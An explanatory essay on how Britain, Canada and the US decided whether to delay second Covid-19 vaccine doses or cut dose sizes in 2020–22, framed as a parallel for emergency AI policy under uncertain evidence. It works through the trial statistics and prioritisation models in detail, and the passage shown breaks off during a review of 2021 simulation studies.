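# First-doses-first and fractional dosing: lessons for emergency AI policy

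## The vaccine shortage of 2020–21 and the choices it forced

First-doses-first and fractional dosing make a scarce vaccine reach more people. Under first-doses-first, health services give as many people as possible one dose of a two-dose vaccine and delay everyone's second. Under fractional dosing, they give each person less than the authorised dose. Both ideas came up in the winter of 2020–21, when countries had far less Covid-19 vaccine than they needed. Governments had to decide whether to adopt them before anyone had run a trial designed to test either. Britain and Canada delayed second doses. The United States refused to, though in 2022 it cut the dose of the mpox vaccine to a fifth.

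These decisions may interest people who regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They too may have to choose between acting on little evidence and waiting for better evidence while the public stays exposed to harm, a choice that writers on AI policy call the evidence dilemma. The vaccine officials published their reasons and numbers, and later data showed how their guesses turned out, so outsiders can follow the reasoning. The parallel is an inference, however, and it is loose in places. Vaccine officials were extrapolating a few weeks beyond large randomised trials, whereas an official deciding about a new AI model may have no trial to extrapolate from.

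### What a two-dose trial measures

A new vaccine can take 10 to 20 years to discover, develop and approve, according to *Module 4 Chair's Statement* by Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The German company BioNTech started work on its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, and by December it and its American partner Pfizer had results from a trial of more than 43,000 people.

The companies randomly assigned volunteers aged 16 and over to two groups of equal size. One group received two injections of vaccine 21 days apart, and the other received two injections of salt water on the same schedule. Researchers confirmed each case of Covid-19 with a laboratory test and compared the number of cases in each group. For the main result, they counted only illnesses that began at least seven days after the second injection, because immunity takes time to build.

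They found 8 cases among the vaccinated and 162 among the others. Vaccine efficacy is the percentage fall in disease that such a comparison shows:

efficacy = 100 × (1 − rate of disease in the vaccine group ÷ rate of disease in the placebo group)

The vaccinated group had 8 cases over 2,214 person-years of observation (one person-year is one person followed for a year, or two people for six months each), a rate of 3.6 per 1,000 person-years. The placebo group had 162 cases over 2,222 person-years, a rate of 72.9. The vaccinated group's rate was about a twentieth of the placebo group's, which makes the efficacy 95%. Of about 18,000 vaccinated people, 8 caught the disease over the short period of the trial, so 95% efficacy does not mean that five in every hundred did, as people often think.

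Eight cases could easily have been five or twelve by chance. Statisticians therefore give the estimate a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. For the whole trial, the interval was narrow, from 90.0% to 97.9%. Among participants aged 75 and over, five people on placebo fell ill and nobody on the vaccine did, so the estimated efficacy was 100%, with an interval from −13.1% to 100%. On those five cases alone, nobody could rule out that the vaccine did nothing for this age group. Intervals narrow as more people fall ill, so even an enormous trial can give a wide interval for an age group or a week with few cases. This mattered in December 2020, because the estimates of protection from a single dose came from a short stretch of the trial with few cases.

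Once a vaccine is in ordinary use, researchers can estimate the same percentage from health records, and they call this estimate vaccine effectiveness. It is typically lower than efficacy, according to *Extended dose intervals for COVID-19 vaccines to optimize early vaccine rollout* (2021) from Canada's National Advisory Committee on Immunization (NACI).

Pfizer's 95% efficacy figure applies to two doses of a set size, given three weeks apart. The companies tested only that gap, so their result doesn't compare it with six or twelve weeks. The gap varied in trials of the vaccine that Oxford University developed with the company AstraZeneca. Voysey, Clemens and colleagues (2021) pooled results from Britain and Brazil in *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2*. The researchers had planned those trials around a single dose, and added a second after seeing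 how strongly it raised antibodies in early volunteers. Rewriting the protocols and making a new batch took time, so the gap grew beyond the planned four weeks. Among people who had two standard doses, the median gap was 69 days in Britain and 36 in Brazil.

Efficacy after two standard doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine was 62.1%, with a confidence interval from 41.0% to 75.7%. It was 53.4% for people who waited less than six weeks between doses and 65.4% for those who waited longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, the AstraZeneca researchers had accidentally collected some evidence about long gaps, while Pfizer had almost none.

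### Regulators and advisory committees

A regulator decides whether a company may supply a vaccine. In Britain this is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), whose scientists examine laboratory studies, trial results and manufacturing quality, as described in the MHRA's *UK medicines regulator gives approval for first UK COVID-19 vaccine*. Full approval is slow, so in an emergency a regulator can issue an emergency authorisation, which temporarily permits a product's use before then. The MHRA did so under Regulation 174 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar power in the United States. The conditions of an emergency authorisation include the size of the dose and the timing of the second dose.

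An advisory committee instead considers who should get an authorised vaccine first, and on what timetable, given the supply and how the disease is spreading. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) advises the government on these questions. JCVI's *Optimising the COVID-19 vaccination programme for maximum short-term impact* (2021) says that the committee often reasons from first principles and regularly recommends schedules that differ from the authorised one. NACI does the same job in Canada and has a remit to weigh economics, ethics, equity, feasibility and public acceptability, none of which a manufacturer's efficacy trial measures. It too warns that its advice may differ from the manufacturer's instructions.

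It is fairly common for vaccines to be given on a schedule that differs from the one on the label. The departure in 2020 was unusual for its size and for how little time anyone had to consider it. Countries also differed in who made the final decision.

### December 2020

The MHRA authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020, the first authorisation of a Covid-19 vaccine by any regulator, according to the companies. Britain had agreed to buy 40 million doses for delivery in 2020 and 2021, according to BioNTech (2020). The MHRA authorised the AstraZeneca vaccine on 30 December. Britain had ordered 100 million doses of it, enough for 50 million people, as reported in DW's *Coronavirus* (2020). Together, the two orders would have given two doses each to 70 million people, more than the population of the United Kingdom.

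Enough doses were on order, but they would arrive over many months, and the people most likely to die needed them that winter. The JCVI judged that supply, rather than the number of staff able to give injections, was limiting the pace of vaccination, so more nurses or clinics would not have helped much. The choice was to wait for the next delivery or to use the current one differently.

Waiting was becoming more dangerous by the week because a new variant of the virus, which the World Health Organization later named Alpha, was spreading through Britain. Government advisers estimated that its transmission rate was 71% higher than that of other variants (interval 67% to 75%), as reported in The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020). On 29 December the UK reported more than 53,000 new cases, most of them Alpha, according to a second BMJ report.

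The JCVI had already ranked nine priority groups. Care home residents and their carers came first, followed by people over 80 and health workers, then progressively younger age groups down to everyone over 50, with younger adults in poor health placed partway through the list. The JCVI estimated that these groups accounted for around 99% of preventable Covid-19 deaths. While supply was short, giving one person on the list a second dose meant that someone else on it waited longer for a first.

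### Delaying doses and shrinking them

Suppose a clinic has 100 doses in January, expects another 100 in late March, and has 100 elderly patients. Under the trial schedule, it gives 50 of them two doses in January, three weeks apart, and the other 50 get nothing until the March delivery. Under first-doses-first, it gives all 100 patients one dose in January and their second in March.

By April, both plans have used the same amount of vaccine and nearly everyone has had two doses. Over the winter, the trial schedule leaves half the patients well protected and half with no protection, while first-doses-first gives all of them whatever protection one dose provides. First-doses-first relies on the March delivery for second doses, so it goes wrong if that delivery fails to come. It also goes wrong if one dose protects poorly, if its protection fades before March, or if a late second dose works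 less well than a prompt one.

With fractional dosing, the clinic instead splits each of its January doses in half and gives all 100 patients two half doses, three weeks apart. If it can go down to a fifth of a dose, the same stock covers 250 people with two injections each. The clinic doesn't need the March delivery for second doses, so it can use that delivery for new patients. However, every recipient gets less vaccine than the trial participants did, and it may not be enough. A clinic could also combine the plans by giving one small dose now and another later, but then both the dose size and the interval would differ from anything the manufacturer had tested.

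A measurement discrepancy had already led to an unplanned test of a reduced dose. Two methods of counting the virus particles in a batch of AstraZeneca vaccine gave different results, so 1,367 of the British participants in the main analysis received a first injection of somewhat under half strength, followed by a normal second one. Efficacy in this group was 90.0%, against 62.1% for two full doses. Voysey and colleagues pointed out that a small first dose could free a good deal of vaccine when supplies were tight, and that the confidence intervals were wide enough to call for more data. The 90.0% estimate rests on 3 cases among the vaccinated and 30 among the controls. Nobody in the low-dose group was over 55, and more than half had waited at least 12 weeks for the second dose, so the group differed from the full-dose group in age and interval as well as dose. When the researchers compared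 only people in the same age range with gaps of more than eight weeks, the advantage of the low first dose was no longer statistically significant.

### Five decisions

- 30 December 2020, United Kingdom. The MHRA's *Oxford University/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine approved* set the gap for that vaccine at 4 to 12 weeks and changed the gap for Pfizer's to "at least 21 days", with no upper limit. The JCVI advised giving first doses priority, with the second dose of either vaccine up to 12 weeks later. The UK Chief Medical Officers, the senior government doctors of the four nations, endorsed this and said that second doses would come towards the end of the 12 weeks.
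- 4 January 2021, United States. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, and Peter Marks, the head of its centre for vaccines and other biological products, turned down both ways of stretching supply. Longer gaps and half doses were reasonable things to study in trials, the FDA (2021) held, but as policy they were "premature". The gaps stayed at 21 days for Pfizer's vaccine and 28 for Moderna's, the other vaccine then in American use.
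- 3 March 2021, Canada. NACI, which had accepted a gap of six weeks in January, now recommended up to four months. Canada expected 6 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in the first quarter of the year, 23 million in the second and 55 million in the third. On those figures a four-month gap would allow a first dose for about 80% of people aged 16 and over by the end of June.
- 14 May 2021, United Kingdom. With another variant spreading, B.1.617.2 (later Delta), ministers brought second doses forward from 12 weeks to 8 for people in the nine priority groups who were still waiting, as announced in the UK government's *Most vulnerable offered second dose of COVID-19 vaccine earlier*. Adults under 50 stayed on 12 weeks. The JCVI said the change was possible only because everyone in the priority groups had already had the offer of a first dose.
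- 9 August 2022, United States. Facing almost 9,000 cases of mpox, then called monkeypox, and too little vaccine, the FDA authorised a fifth of the usual dose for adults at high risk, as reported in Axios' *FDA authorizes monkeypox vaccines for emergency use* (2022). Staff would inject 0.1 millilitres into the skin instead of 0.5 millilitres into the fat beneath it, which could yield up to five times as many doses, according to the CDC's *FDA Authorizes Emergency Use of Monkeypox JYNNEOS Vaccine*. High-risk patients under 18 kept the injection under the skin, as set out in the FDA's *JYNNEOS Vaccine* (2022).

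British and American officials made the first two decisions five days apart, using data from the same Pfizer trial. They disagreed about how much anyone could conclude from it about the weeks after a single dose.

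## How protection from one dose was estimated from trials of two

The Pfizer trial had no one-dose group, because everyone in the vaccine group was due to have two injections. Estimates of the protection from one dose therefore had to come from the roughly three weeks between the injections. The published paper on the trial reports that 39 vaccinated people and 82 people on placebo fell ill with Covid-19 in that period, an efficacy of 52.4%, with a confidence interval from 29.5% to 68.4%.

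At the JCVI's meeting on 22 December 2020, scientists from Public Health England told the committee that they estimated a much higher figure, about 90%. They used data that committee members already had, and later set out the calculation in *Report to JCVI on estimated efficacy of a single dose*. Their estimate was higher than 52.4% because it left out the first two weeks after the injection.

### Leaving out the first two weeks

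People who fall ill a few days after an injection have usually caught the virus before the vaccine could help them. The trial's graph of cases over time fits this. The two groups fell ill at about the same rate at first, and then their lines separated, from about day 10 in Public Health England's reading and from about day 14 according to the FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine Emergency Use Authorization Review Memorandum*. The 52.4% figure averages the vaccine's efficacy before and after the lines separated.

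The paper gave no separate figure for days 15 to 21, but the FDA's memorandum had the running totals needed to calculate one. By day 14 after the first injection, 37 vaccinated people and 55 people on placebo had fallen ill. By day 21, the totals were 39 and 73. So 2 vaccinated people and 18 on placebo fell ill from day 15 to day 21.

Public Health England divided these cases by the number of people still under observation at day 21:

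vaccine group: 2 ÷ 20,481 = 0.0098%

placebo group: 18 ÷ 20,366 = 0.0884%

efficacy = 100 × (1 − 0.0098 ÷ 0.0884) = 89%

The confidence interval ran from 52% to 97%. It is so wide because the estimate rests on two vaccinated people. A standard approximation reproduces it. The ratio of the two rates is 0.110, and its margin of error is a factor of e^(1.96 × √(1/2 + 1/18)), or about 4.3. Dividing and multiplying 0.110 by 4.3 gives 0.026 and 0.476, hence efficacies of 97% and 52%. The 1/2 under the square root comes from the two vaccinated cases, and it accounts for nine-tenths of the uncertainty. If four vaccinated people had fallen ill that week, the estimate would have been 78%. (The lower limit of 52% is close to the published 52.4% only by coincidence.)

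Public Health England had a biological reason for excluding the early days, which matters because analysts who choose a time window after seeing the graph can easily choose one that flatters the vaccine. The trial's designers had already accepted the same reasoning when they left the first week after the second injection out of the main result. The calculation also kept the benefit of randomisation, because only 92 of about 42,000 people had fallen ill by day 14, so the remaining groups were almost exactly those created by chance. Later records fit the choice too. *Pfizer-BioNTech mRNA BNT162b2 Covid-19 vaccine protection against variants of concern* put effectiveness against infection with Alpha at about 10% in each of the first two weeks after a first dose.

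Danuta Skowronski and Gaston De Serres, two researchers in Canada, made the same estimate from the FDA's documents and got 92.6%, as reported in the Cyprus Mail's *Researchers urge delay in administering Pfizer vaccine's second dose* (2021). *Should We Delay the Second COVID-19 Vaccine Dose* gives their confidence interval as 69.0% to 98.3%. They seem to have counted every case from day 15 until the second injection, instead of stopping at day 21. Subtracting the first fortnight's cases from the totals of 39 in the vaccine group and 82 in the placebo group leaves 2 and 27, which gives 92.6%. The extra nine placebo cases after day 21 would then be people whose second injection was late. Skowronski and De Serres warned, as others had, that nobody knew how long the protection lasted.

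### Borrowing a week from the second dose

Public Health England also calculated efficacy for a longer window, up to day 28, by which time 41 vaccinated people and 97 on placebo had fallen ill. The table shows the cases in each period. Public Health England did not publish an efficacy for the first two weeks. The same formula gives 33%, but the difference between the two groups in that period could be due to chance.

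| Days after first injection | Cases, vaccine | Cases, placebo | Efficacy (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | 37 | 55 | 33% |
| 15–21 | 2 | 18 | 89% (52–97) |
| 22–28 | 2 | 24 | 92% (65–98) |
| 15–28 | 4 | 42 | 91% (74–97) |

The interval for days 15 to 28 is much narrower because it is based on 46 cases instead of 20. However, most volunteers had their second injection at around day 21, so the last week is evidence about one dose only if the second had no effect for its first seven days. That assumption is reasonable, but the immune system usually responds faster to a second exposure than to a first, and a quick response would make one dose look more effective than it was. The 89% figure for days 15 to 21 is better evidence because it doesn't need this assumption, even though its interval is wider.

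Public Health England concluded that efficacy was "at least 74%", the lower bound of the confidence interval for the longer window. This was too confident, because the true value can lie below a confidence interval, and the interval accounts for chance but not for a wrong assumption about the second dose. Ministers were more careful in a written answer to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*), pointing out that the 91% estimate included a week after the second dose and that no estimate existed for a single dose beyond 21 days.

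### AstraZeneca and Moderna

Unlike Pfizer's trials, the AstraZeneca trials included a large number of people who waited many weeks for a second injection. Researchers ran an exploratory analysis, outside the trials' main plan, of people who had received one dose. They counted cases from 21 days after the first injection until the second injection or 12 weeks after the first, whichever came sooner. Of 7,998 vaccinated people, 12 fell ill, compared with 44 of 7,982 in the control group, which gives an efficacy of 72.8%. The official figure was 73.0%, with a confidence interval from 48.8% to 85.8%. The small difference probably reflects an adjustment for how long each person was observed.

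These figures average single-dose protection over up to nine weeks, so a vaccine that protected very well in week four and poorly in week eleven could produce the same 73%. People left the analysis when they had a second dose, so the results for later weeks depend on those who waited longest. Most of them were British, because the gaps between doses were longer in Britain than in Brazil. The delays came largely from manufacturing and redesign rather than volunteers' choices, so they are unlikely to have biased the comparison much.

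Outsiders could not fully check the figure at first. Wei Shen Lim, who chaired the JCVI's Covid-19 work, said on 30 December that he was unsure whether all the data behind it were public, as Holton, Sandle and Smout reported for Reuters. Further trial results soon supported it. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, described 73–78% protection for at least 90 days after one dose.

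The evidence for a single dose of Moderna's vaccine is weaker than for Pfizer's, though the efficacy figures look as good. The FDA's *Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document* gives results for participants who had received only one injection when the company first analysed its data. Of the more than 30,000 people in the trial, this group included 996 who received the vaccine and 1,079 who received the placebo. Seven people in the vaccine group and 39 in the placebo group fell ill, an efficacy of 80.2% (interval 55.2% to 92.5%). After the first 14 days, there were 2 cases among 983 vaccinated participants and 28 among 1,059 who received the placebo, an efficacy of 92.1% (68.8% to 99.1%).

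Randomisation makes the vaccine and placebo groups alike at the start of a trial, but it doesn't make the people who miss a second injection alike, because they miss it for reasons that arise after the start. Half the one-dose participants had been in the trial for 28 days or less, and the range was 1 to 108 days, so some had joined recently while others must have missed an appointment. The rate in the one-dose placebo group, which had 39 cases, was roughly 400 per 1,000 person-years, compared with 33 in the placebo group of the trial's main analysis. The most likely explanation is that people who caught Covid-19 between injections did not have the second. The one-dose group would then contain nearly everyone who had fallen ill early and only a few of those who had stayed well.

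The efficacy estimate would still be about right if illness and missed appointments removed people from both groups in the same way. But a vaccinated person might skip the second dose after a bad reaction to the first, which would rarely happen on placebo, and nobody had measured such effects. The FDA called the one-dose participants a "small, non-random sample". That description is fair for Moderna but not for Public Health England's Pfizer estimate for days 15 to 21, which compared nearly everyone in the two randomised groups.

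### What the trials left open

For Pfizer's vaccine, the biggest unknown was how well one dose protected people from week 4 to week 12, when the British plan would have them waiting for their second. Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, quoted the JCVI's minutes from the end of November in his statement to the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2025). Members had looked at models of longer gaps between doses and noted that the benefit depended heavily on how fast protection from the first dose wore off. They had no measurement of that for Pfizer's vaccine. Whitty spoke to Pfizer on 29 December and recalled that its staff understood the public health case but could not endorse the change, likely because they had no data of their own.

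The trials also provided little evidence on how well one dose protected older people, who were first in line for the vaccine in Britain. In one of the Pfizer trial's main analysis groups, only 1,712 of the 40,277 people (about 4%) were 75 or over. If cases were spread evenly by age, about one of the 20 cases in days 15 to 21 would have been in someone that old. Moderna's final results gave some reason for concern, because even after two doses efficacy was 86.4% in people aged 65 and over, against 95.6% in younger adults, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Minutes from November show that the JCVI meant to look further at risk by age.

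The plan was meant mainly to prevent deaths and hospital admissions, but the trials of the two mRNA vaccines provided almost no evidence of how well a single dose did this. Before the second Pfizer injection, there were four severe cases in the placebo group and none in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 100% with an interval from −51.5% to 100%. Among Moderna's one-dose participants, there were four severe cases in the placebo group and two in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 42.6% with an interval from −300.8% to 94.8%. The results for AstraZeneca's vaccine were more encouraging, with the JCVI reporting high protection against hospital admission from 21 days after the first dose until two weeks after the second. Vaccines commonly protect at least as well against severe illness as against mild illness, so the committee had reason to be optimistic about Pfizer's too, but it was relying on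 that general pattern and not on the trial.

None of the estimates accounted for Alpha. Pfizer's trial took place mainly in the United States, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, and its analysis included cases only up to 14 November, before Alpha was widely known. Public Health England's report doesn't mention the variant. Alpha was the reason for hurrying, but it also made the single-dose figures less certain, because they described protection against older forms of the virus.

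### Filling the gaps from other vaccines

The JCVI based its case for a 12-week gap on the Pfizer numbers and on what its members knew about vaccines in general. With most vaccines, a longer wait between the first dose and the booster produces a stronger response to the booster. According to the *Third Witness Statement of Wei Shen Lim* (Lim, 2025), members saw the same pattern in AstraZeneca's trials, where immune responses were better after 12 weeks than after shorter gaps. This did not surprise them, because it followed from first principles and from experience with many other vaccines. On 22 December they agreed that the gap could be up to 12 weeks for both vaccines, since they saw no strong reason why the argument would differ much between the two.

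The committee had also departed from manufacturers' schedules before. In an earlier statement to the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2025), Lim mentioned reduced-dose schedules for the human papillomavirus vaccine, which prevents cervical cancer, and for pneumococcal vaccines, which prevent pneumonia and meningitis. The November minutes mention a decision to give more children a single dose of flu vaccine. These precedents are weak evidence of how fast protection from a single mRNA dose would fade in an 85-year-old, because all three vaccines work differently from Pfizer's and the programmes were mostly for the young.

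This reasoning involved two claims. One was that a late second dose would work as well as an early one, or better, which had good support from a pattern across many vaccines and from AstraZeneca's trials. The other was that protection from the first dose would last until the second. For AstraZeneca, the committee had a direct but rough estimate, and its statement that protection "likely lasts for a duration of 12 weeks" was reasonable. For Pfizer, it relied only on the similarity between the vaccines, saying that there was a lack of evidence for a substantial difference. But nobody had looked for a difference. Pfizer's vaccine delivers genetic instructions in fatty particles and AstraZeneca's in a harmless virus, and no mRNA vaccine had been in general use before that month.

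Researchers could measure neutralising antibodies, which block the virus from entering cells, in the blood of people who had had one dose. But they did not know what level was enough, so they could not use these measurements to estimate protection. Quebec's public health institute, INSPQ, noted that nobody had identified a protective level in humans. The only evidence was from experiments on rhesus macaques, in which low levels had protected animals given Pfizer's vaccine. This was consistent with good protection from one dose, but the experiments could not show how long protection would last in people.

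A steep fall in Pfizer's protection between weeks 3 and 12 would have been unusual for a vaccine that worked this well at week 3, so the JCVI's inference was a sensible bet. Its statement gave the days on which the 89% was based and called protection "short-term", but readers had to work out for themselves that no Pfizer data went past the third week. The JCVI could have told the public more clearly that the 89% came from a trial and the 12 weeks from judgement.

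### How the FDA read the same weeks

When the FDA's scientists reviewed Pfizer's application, they accepted that one dose seemed to give some protection, but added that the result "cannot support a conclusion on the efficacy of a single dose". Nobody had planned the analysis, most participants had a second dose after three weeks, and the trial had no single-dose group for comparison. The scientists said much the same about Moderna's application.

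On 4 January 2021 the FDA (2021) said that people were "commonly" misinterpreting the first-dose data. In the Pfizer trial 98% of participants had received both doses, and in the Moderna trial 92%. Most of the others were observed only briefly, so the FDA argued that the companies' single-dose percentages could not show how strong protection was or how long it lasted. This criticism was right about anyone who quoted Moderna's 80.2% as the efficacy of one dose. It was also right about duration for both vaccines, and the British government accepted the same limit in its answer to Parliament.

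The FDA's objection was weaker against the Pfizer estimate. The 89% came from almost the whole trial during the week before the second injection was due, rather than from the 2% of people who missed that injection. Everybody had had one dose by that week, so the lack of a single-dose group didn't matter. The FDA's reasons cast doubt on protection in week 8, but gave little cause to doubt that one dose protected well in week 3. For anyone planning a long gap between doses, the published 52.4% was more misleading than the 89%, because it was lowered by the days just after the first dose, which occur on any schedule.

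The FDA also cited some indication that a stronger immune response lasts longer, so protection from a single dose, which produces a weaker response, might wear off sooner. The JCVI assumed the same, and said that protection from the first dose would wane in the medium term and that everyone would still need a second. Part of the FDA's warning was about regimens that stopped at one dose, which Britain did not propose. According to Whitty's statement to the UK COVID-19 Inquiry, Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, had written on 21 December that the request was to defer the second dose, "not to switch to a one-dose regimen".

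The remaining disagreement was about protection in weeks 4 to 12 after a first dose of Pfizer's vaccine. The JCVI estimated it from data on other vaccines. The FDA declined to make an estimate and told doctors to keep to the schedule until the manufacturers had data supporting a change. A trial of a 12-week gap takes at least 12 weeks, so one that began on the day of the FDA's statement could not have reported before April.

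## How one dose for many was weighed against two doses for fewer

There was too little vaccine for everyone, so the JCVI's advisers used estimates of protection after one dose and after two to compare giving one dose to many people with giving two doses to fewer. They set out the comparison in *Comparison between 1 and 2 dose prioritisation* (2021), an annex to the committee's advice. Hill and Keeling (2021) later gave a fuller version of the same model in *Comparison between one and two dose SARS-CoV-2 vaccine prioritization*, with population and risk figures that let outsiders repeat the calculations.

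### Equal risk

Suppose that everyone has the same risk of dying from Covid-19 and that protection from one dose doesn't fade. With N doses, a health service can give N people one dose or half as many people two. If VE1 is the efficacy of one dose and VE2 the efficacy of two, one dose each prevents deaths in proportion to N × VE1, and two doses each in proportion to N/2 × VE2. One dose each therefore prevents more deaths when

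2 × VE1 > VE2

The modellers assumed that Pfizer's vaccine was 89% effective after one dose and 95% effective after two. On those figures, 100 doses do as much good as 89 perfect vaccinations if 100 people get one each, and as much as 47.5 if 50 people get two. For AstraZeneca's vaccine they assumed 75% and 88%, which makes 100 doses equivalent to 75 perfect vaccinations if 100 people get one each and 44 if 50 people get two.

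Two doses for fewer people would be better only if one dose of Pfizer's vaccine were less than 47.5% effective. The lower limit of Public Health England's interval for one dose, 52%, is above that. The modellers didn't cite a source for their figure of 88% for two doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which is much higher than the 62.1% in the published trials. A lower figure would have strengthened the case for giving one dose.

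First-doses-first works because the first dose provides most of the benefit. In The BMJ's *Maximising the benefit of the UK covid-19 vaccination programme*, the JCVI's deputy chair, Anthony Harnden, and two colleagues estimated that every 260 to 330 first doses given to people over 80 would prevent one death. They assumed 70–90% efficacy and first-wave death rates, which implies that about one in 230 unvaccinated people in this age group would die. At that death rate, a second dose that raised protection from 89% to 95% would prevent one death for about every 3,900 doses.

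### Unequal risk

The simple rule soon becomes inadequate because the risk of death from Covid-19 rises steeply with age. Between September and 21 December 2020, people over 80 made up 5% of England's population and 60% of its Covid-19 deaths. Their risk was about 12 times the population average and nearly 30 times the average among younger people. Six more percentage points of protection for someone at such high risk can be worth more than 89 points for someone at very low risk.

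A second dose for an older person prevents more deaths than a first dose for a younger one when

older person's risk ÷ younger person's risk > VE1 ÷ (VE2 − VE1)

With Pfizer's vaccine, a second dose for the older person does more good than a first dose for the younger one only if the older person's risk is more than about 15 times as high (89 ÷ 6). With AstraZeneca's, the threshold is about 6 times (75 ÷ 13). The threshold depends on the ratio of one-dose to two-dose efficacy, which the modellers called the relative efficacy of the first dose and put at 94% for Pfizer and 85% for AstraZeneca. At a relative efficacy of 90%, the threshold is nine times.

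Hill and Keeling's risk figures, which run to the start of February 2021, put the risk of death at 12.3 times the average for people over 80, 3.9 times for ages 75–79, 2.0 for 70–74 and 1.2 for 65–69. At 90%, second doses for the over-80s should come before first doses for a younger group only if the over-80s' risk is more than nine times as high. Their risk was about six times that of people aged 70–74 and about ten times that of people aged 65–69. The best plan at 90% is therefore to give everyone over 70 a first dose, then give the over-80s their second, and then start on people in their sixties.

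This explains an odd result in the annex. At a relative efficacy of 90%, the modellers found that the first 6 million doses should all be first doses, the next 2 million should be second doses for the over-80s, and the next 4 million should be first doses again. England had 7.4 million people over 70. If 80% of them accepted vaccination, their first doses would use about 6 million, and second doses for the over-80s would take about 2 million more. After that, a first dose for someone in their sixties was still worth more than a second dose for anyone else.

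### The switch points

The annex's best-known numbers come from a cruder comparison, in which a health service gives either one dose or two to as many people as its stock allows, starting with the oldest. As the stock grows, extra first doses go to younger people and prevent fewer deaths, so above a certain stock size, giving two doses each becomes the better plan. The modellers estimated that this switch happens at 8.9 million doses if relative efficacy is 85%, and at 13.6 million if it is 90%.

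Hill and Keeling's figures reproduce the 8.9 million doses at which the two strategies give equal benefit. The calculation multiplies the number of people vaccinated in each age group, in millions, by the group's relative risk, and adds up the results. With 80% take-up, 8.9 million single doses reach people down to their early sixties, and the total is 41.1. One dose is 85% as good as two, so the benefit is 0.85 × 41.1 = 34.9. The same stock gives two doses to 4.45 million people, nearly all over 75, and their total is also 34.9.

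The modellers pointed out that 13.6 million doses would be enough for the first four of the JCVI's priority groups, and that 8.9 million would be more than enough for the first three. They concluded that first doses should have priority until everyone over 70 had been offered one. But 13.6 million overstates how long the oldest should wait for their second dose, because a mixed plan is better than either of the rigid ones. At the same 90%, second doses for the over-80s become worthwhile after 6 million doses. The 13.6 million and 8.9 million figures lead to the same milestone only because the first four groups also included health workers and younger people with serious illnesses, so covering them took far more vaccine than the over-70s alone needed.

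### Three weeks or twelve

All of this assumes that a health service hands out a fixed supply of vaccine in one day. Britain was receiving more vaccine every week and planned to give everyone a second dose, so, as the modellers acknowledged, it was choosing whether to give the two doses 3 weeks or 12 weeks apart.

To see how the plans differ, suppose that 2 million doses arrive every week and clinics use them immediately, giving priority to second doses that are due.

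| End of week | 3-week interval: people with at least one dose (with two) | 12-week interval: people with at least one dose (with two) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 million (0) | 6 million (0) |
| 6 | 6 million (6 million) | 12 million (0) |
| 12 | 12 million (12 million) | 24 million (0) |
| 18 | 18 million (18 million) | 24 million (12 million) |
| 24 | 24 million (24 million) | 24 million (24 million) |

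Both plans give the same final result, as they did for the clinic with 100 patients, but the longer interval leaves the oldest people with one dose for nine extra weeks. It also means that from week 13 every delivery goes to second doses, so no one new can start unless supply has grown.

The modellers therefore added that if Britain reached either switch point, 8.9 or 13.6 million doses, in under 12 weeks, it should start second doses for the highest-risk groups before the 12 weeks were up. At 2 million doses a week, it would reach 13.6 million in about seven weeks. By the annex's reasoning, a long delay was right at the start of the campaign, but 12 weeks was probably too long for the oldest people if deliveries went well.

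Hill and Keeling later estimated the best delay between finishing first doses and finishing second doses for the first four priority groups. At 2 million doses a week, the best delay was a little over 6 weeks if one dose was 70% as effective as two, about 10 weeks if it was 80%, and 12 weeks if it was 90%. They attributed Britain's choice partly to other factors, including the AstraZeneca vaccine's better results after a 12-week gap and the wish for one simple message across all groups and vaccines.

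A country could also stretch its supply without changing the interval between doses. The American plan initially held back half of the vaccine from the states, to release it three weeks later for second doses (Stanford FSI, *An Alternative Dose Distribution Of Tight COVID-19 Vaccine Supply*). Joshua Salomon of Stanford and his colleagues argued in a study of 4 January 2021, the day of the FDA's statement, that this kept first doses from people who needed them. Based on their model, they favoured holding back only 10% for the first three weeks and relying on later deliveries for second doses, according to a review by Gonzalez-Parra, Mahmud and Kadelka (2024), *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic*. This is less risky than first-doses-first, because it depends on continued vaccine production rather than on how long one dose protects.

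Ferreira, Canton and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the best time interval between doses in a two-dose vaccination regimen*, simulated an epidemic in São Paulo with steady vaccine deliveries. They compared intervals of 3, 7 and 12 weeks over 300 days, keeping enough stock in reserve for second doses. The 12-week interval led to the fewest deaths when relative efficacy was above about 60%, and the 3-week interval did when it was below about 50%. Changing how fast the virus spread barely moved these thresholds. However, they assumed that immunity did not wane during the 300 days.

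### Forecasts from early 2021

Vaccination can also protect unvaccinated people by slowing an epidemic, an effect the annex left out. Several groups simulated it in early 2021, before anyone knew how the British policy had turned out.

Moghadas, Vilches and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of COVID-19 vaccination strategies with a delayed second dose*, built an agent-based model, which simulates individuals as they meet and infect one another. Their population of 10,000 had the age structure of the United States, and a fifth of it was already immune. Clinics gave 30 doses a day, equivalent to 1 million a day nationally, starting with health workers, over-65s and people with other illnesses. They ran each scenario 1,000 times over a simulated year, comparing the standard schedules with delaying the second dose by up to 15 weeks.

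Under the first assumption, one dose protected equally well for up to 18 weeks, and delaying Pfizer's second dose by 12 weeks prevented an extra 0.41 deaths (interval 0.31 to 0.54) and 0.74 hospital admissions per 10,000 people. Across the United States, that would prevent about 13,500 deaths. The result for Moderna's vaccine was almost the same.

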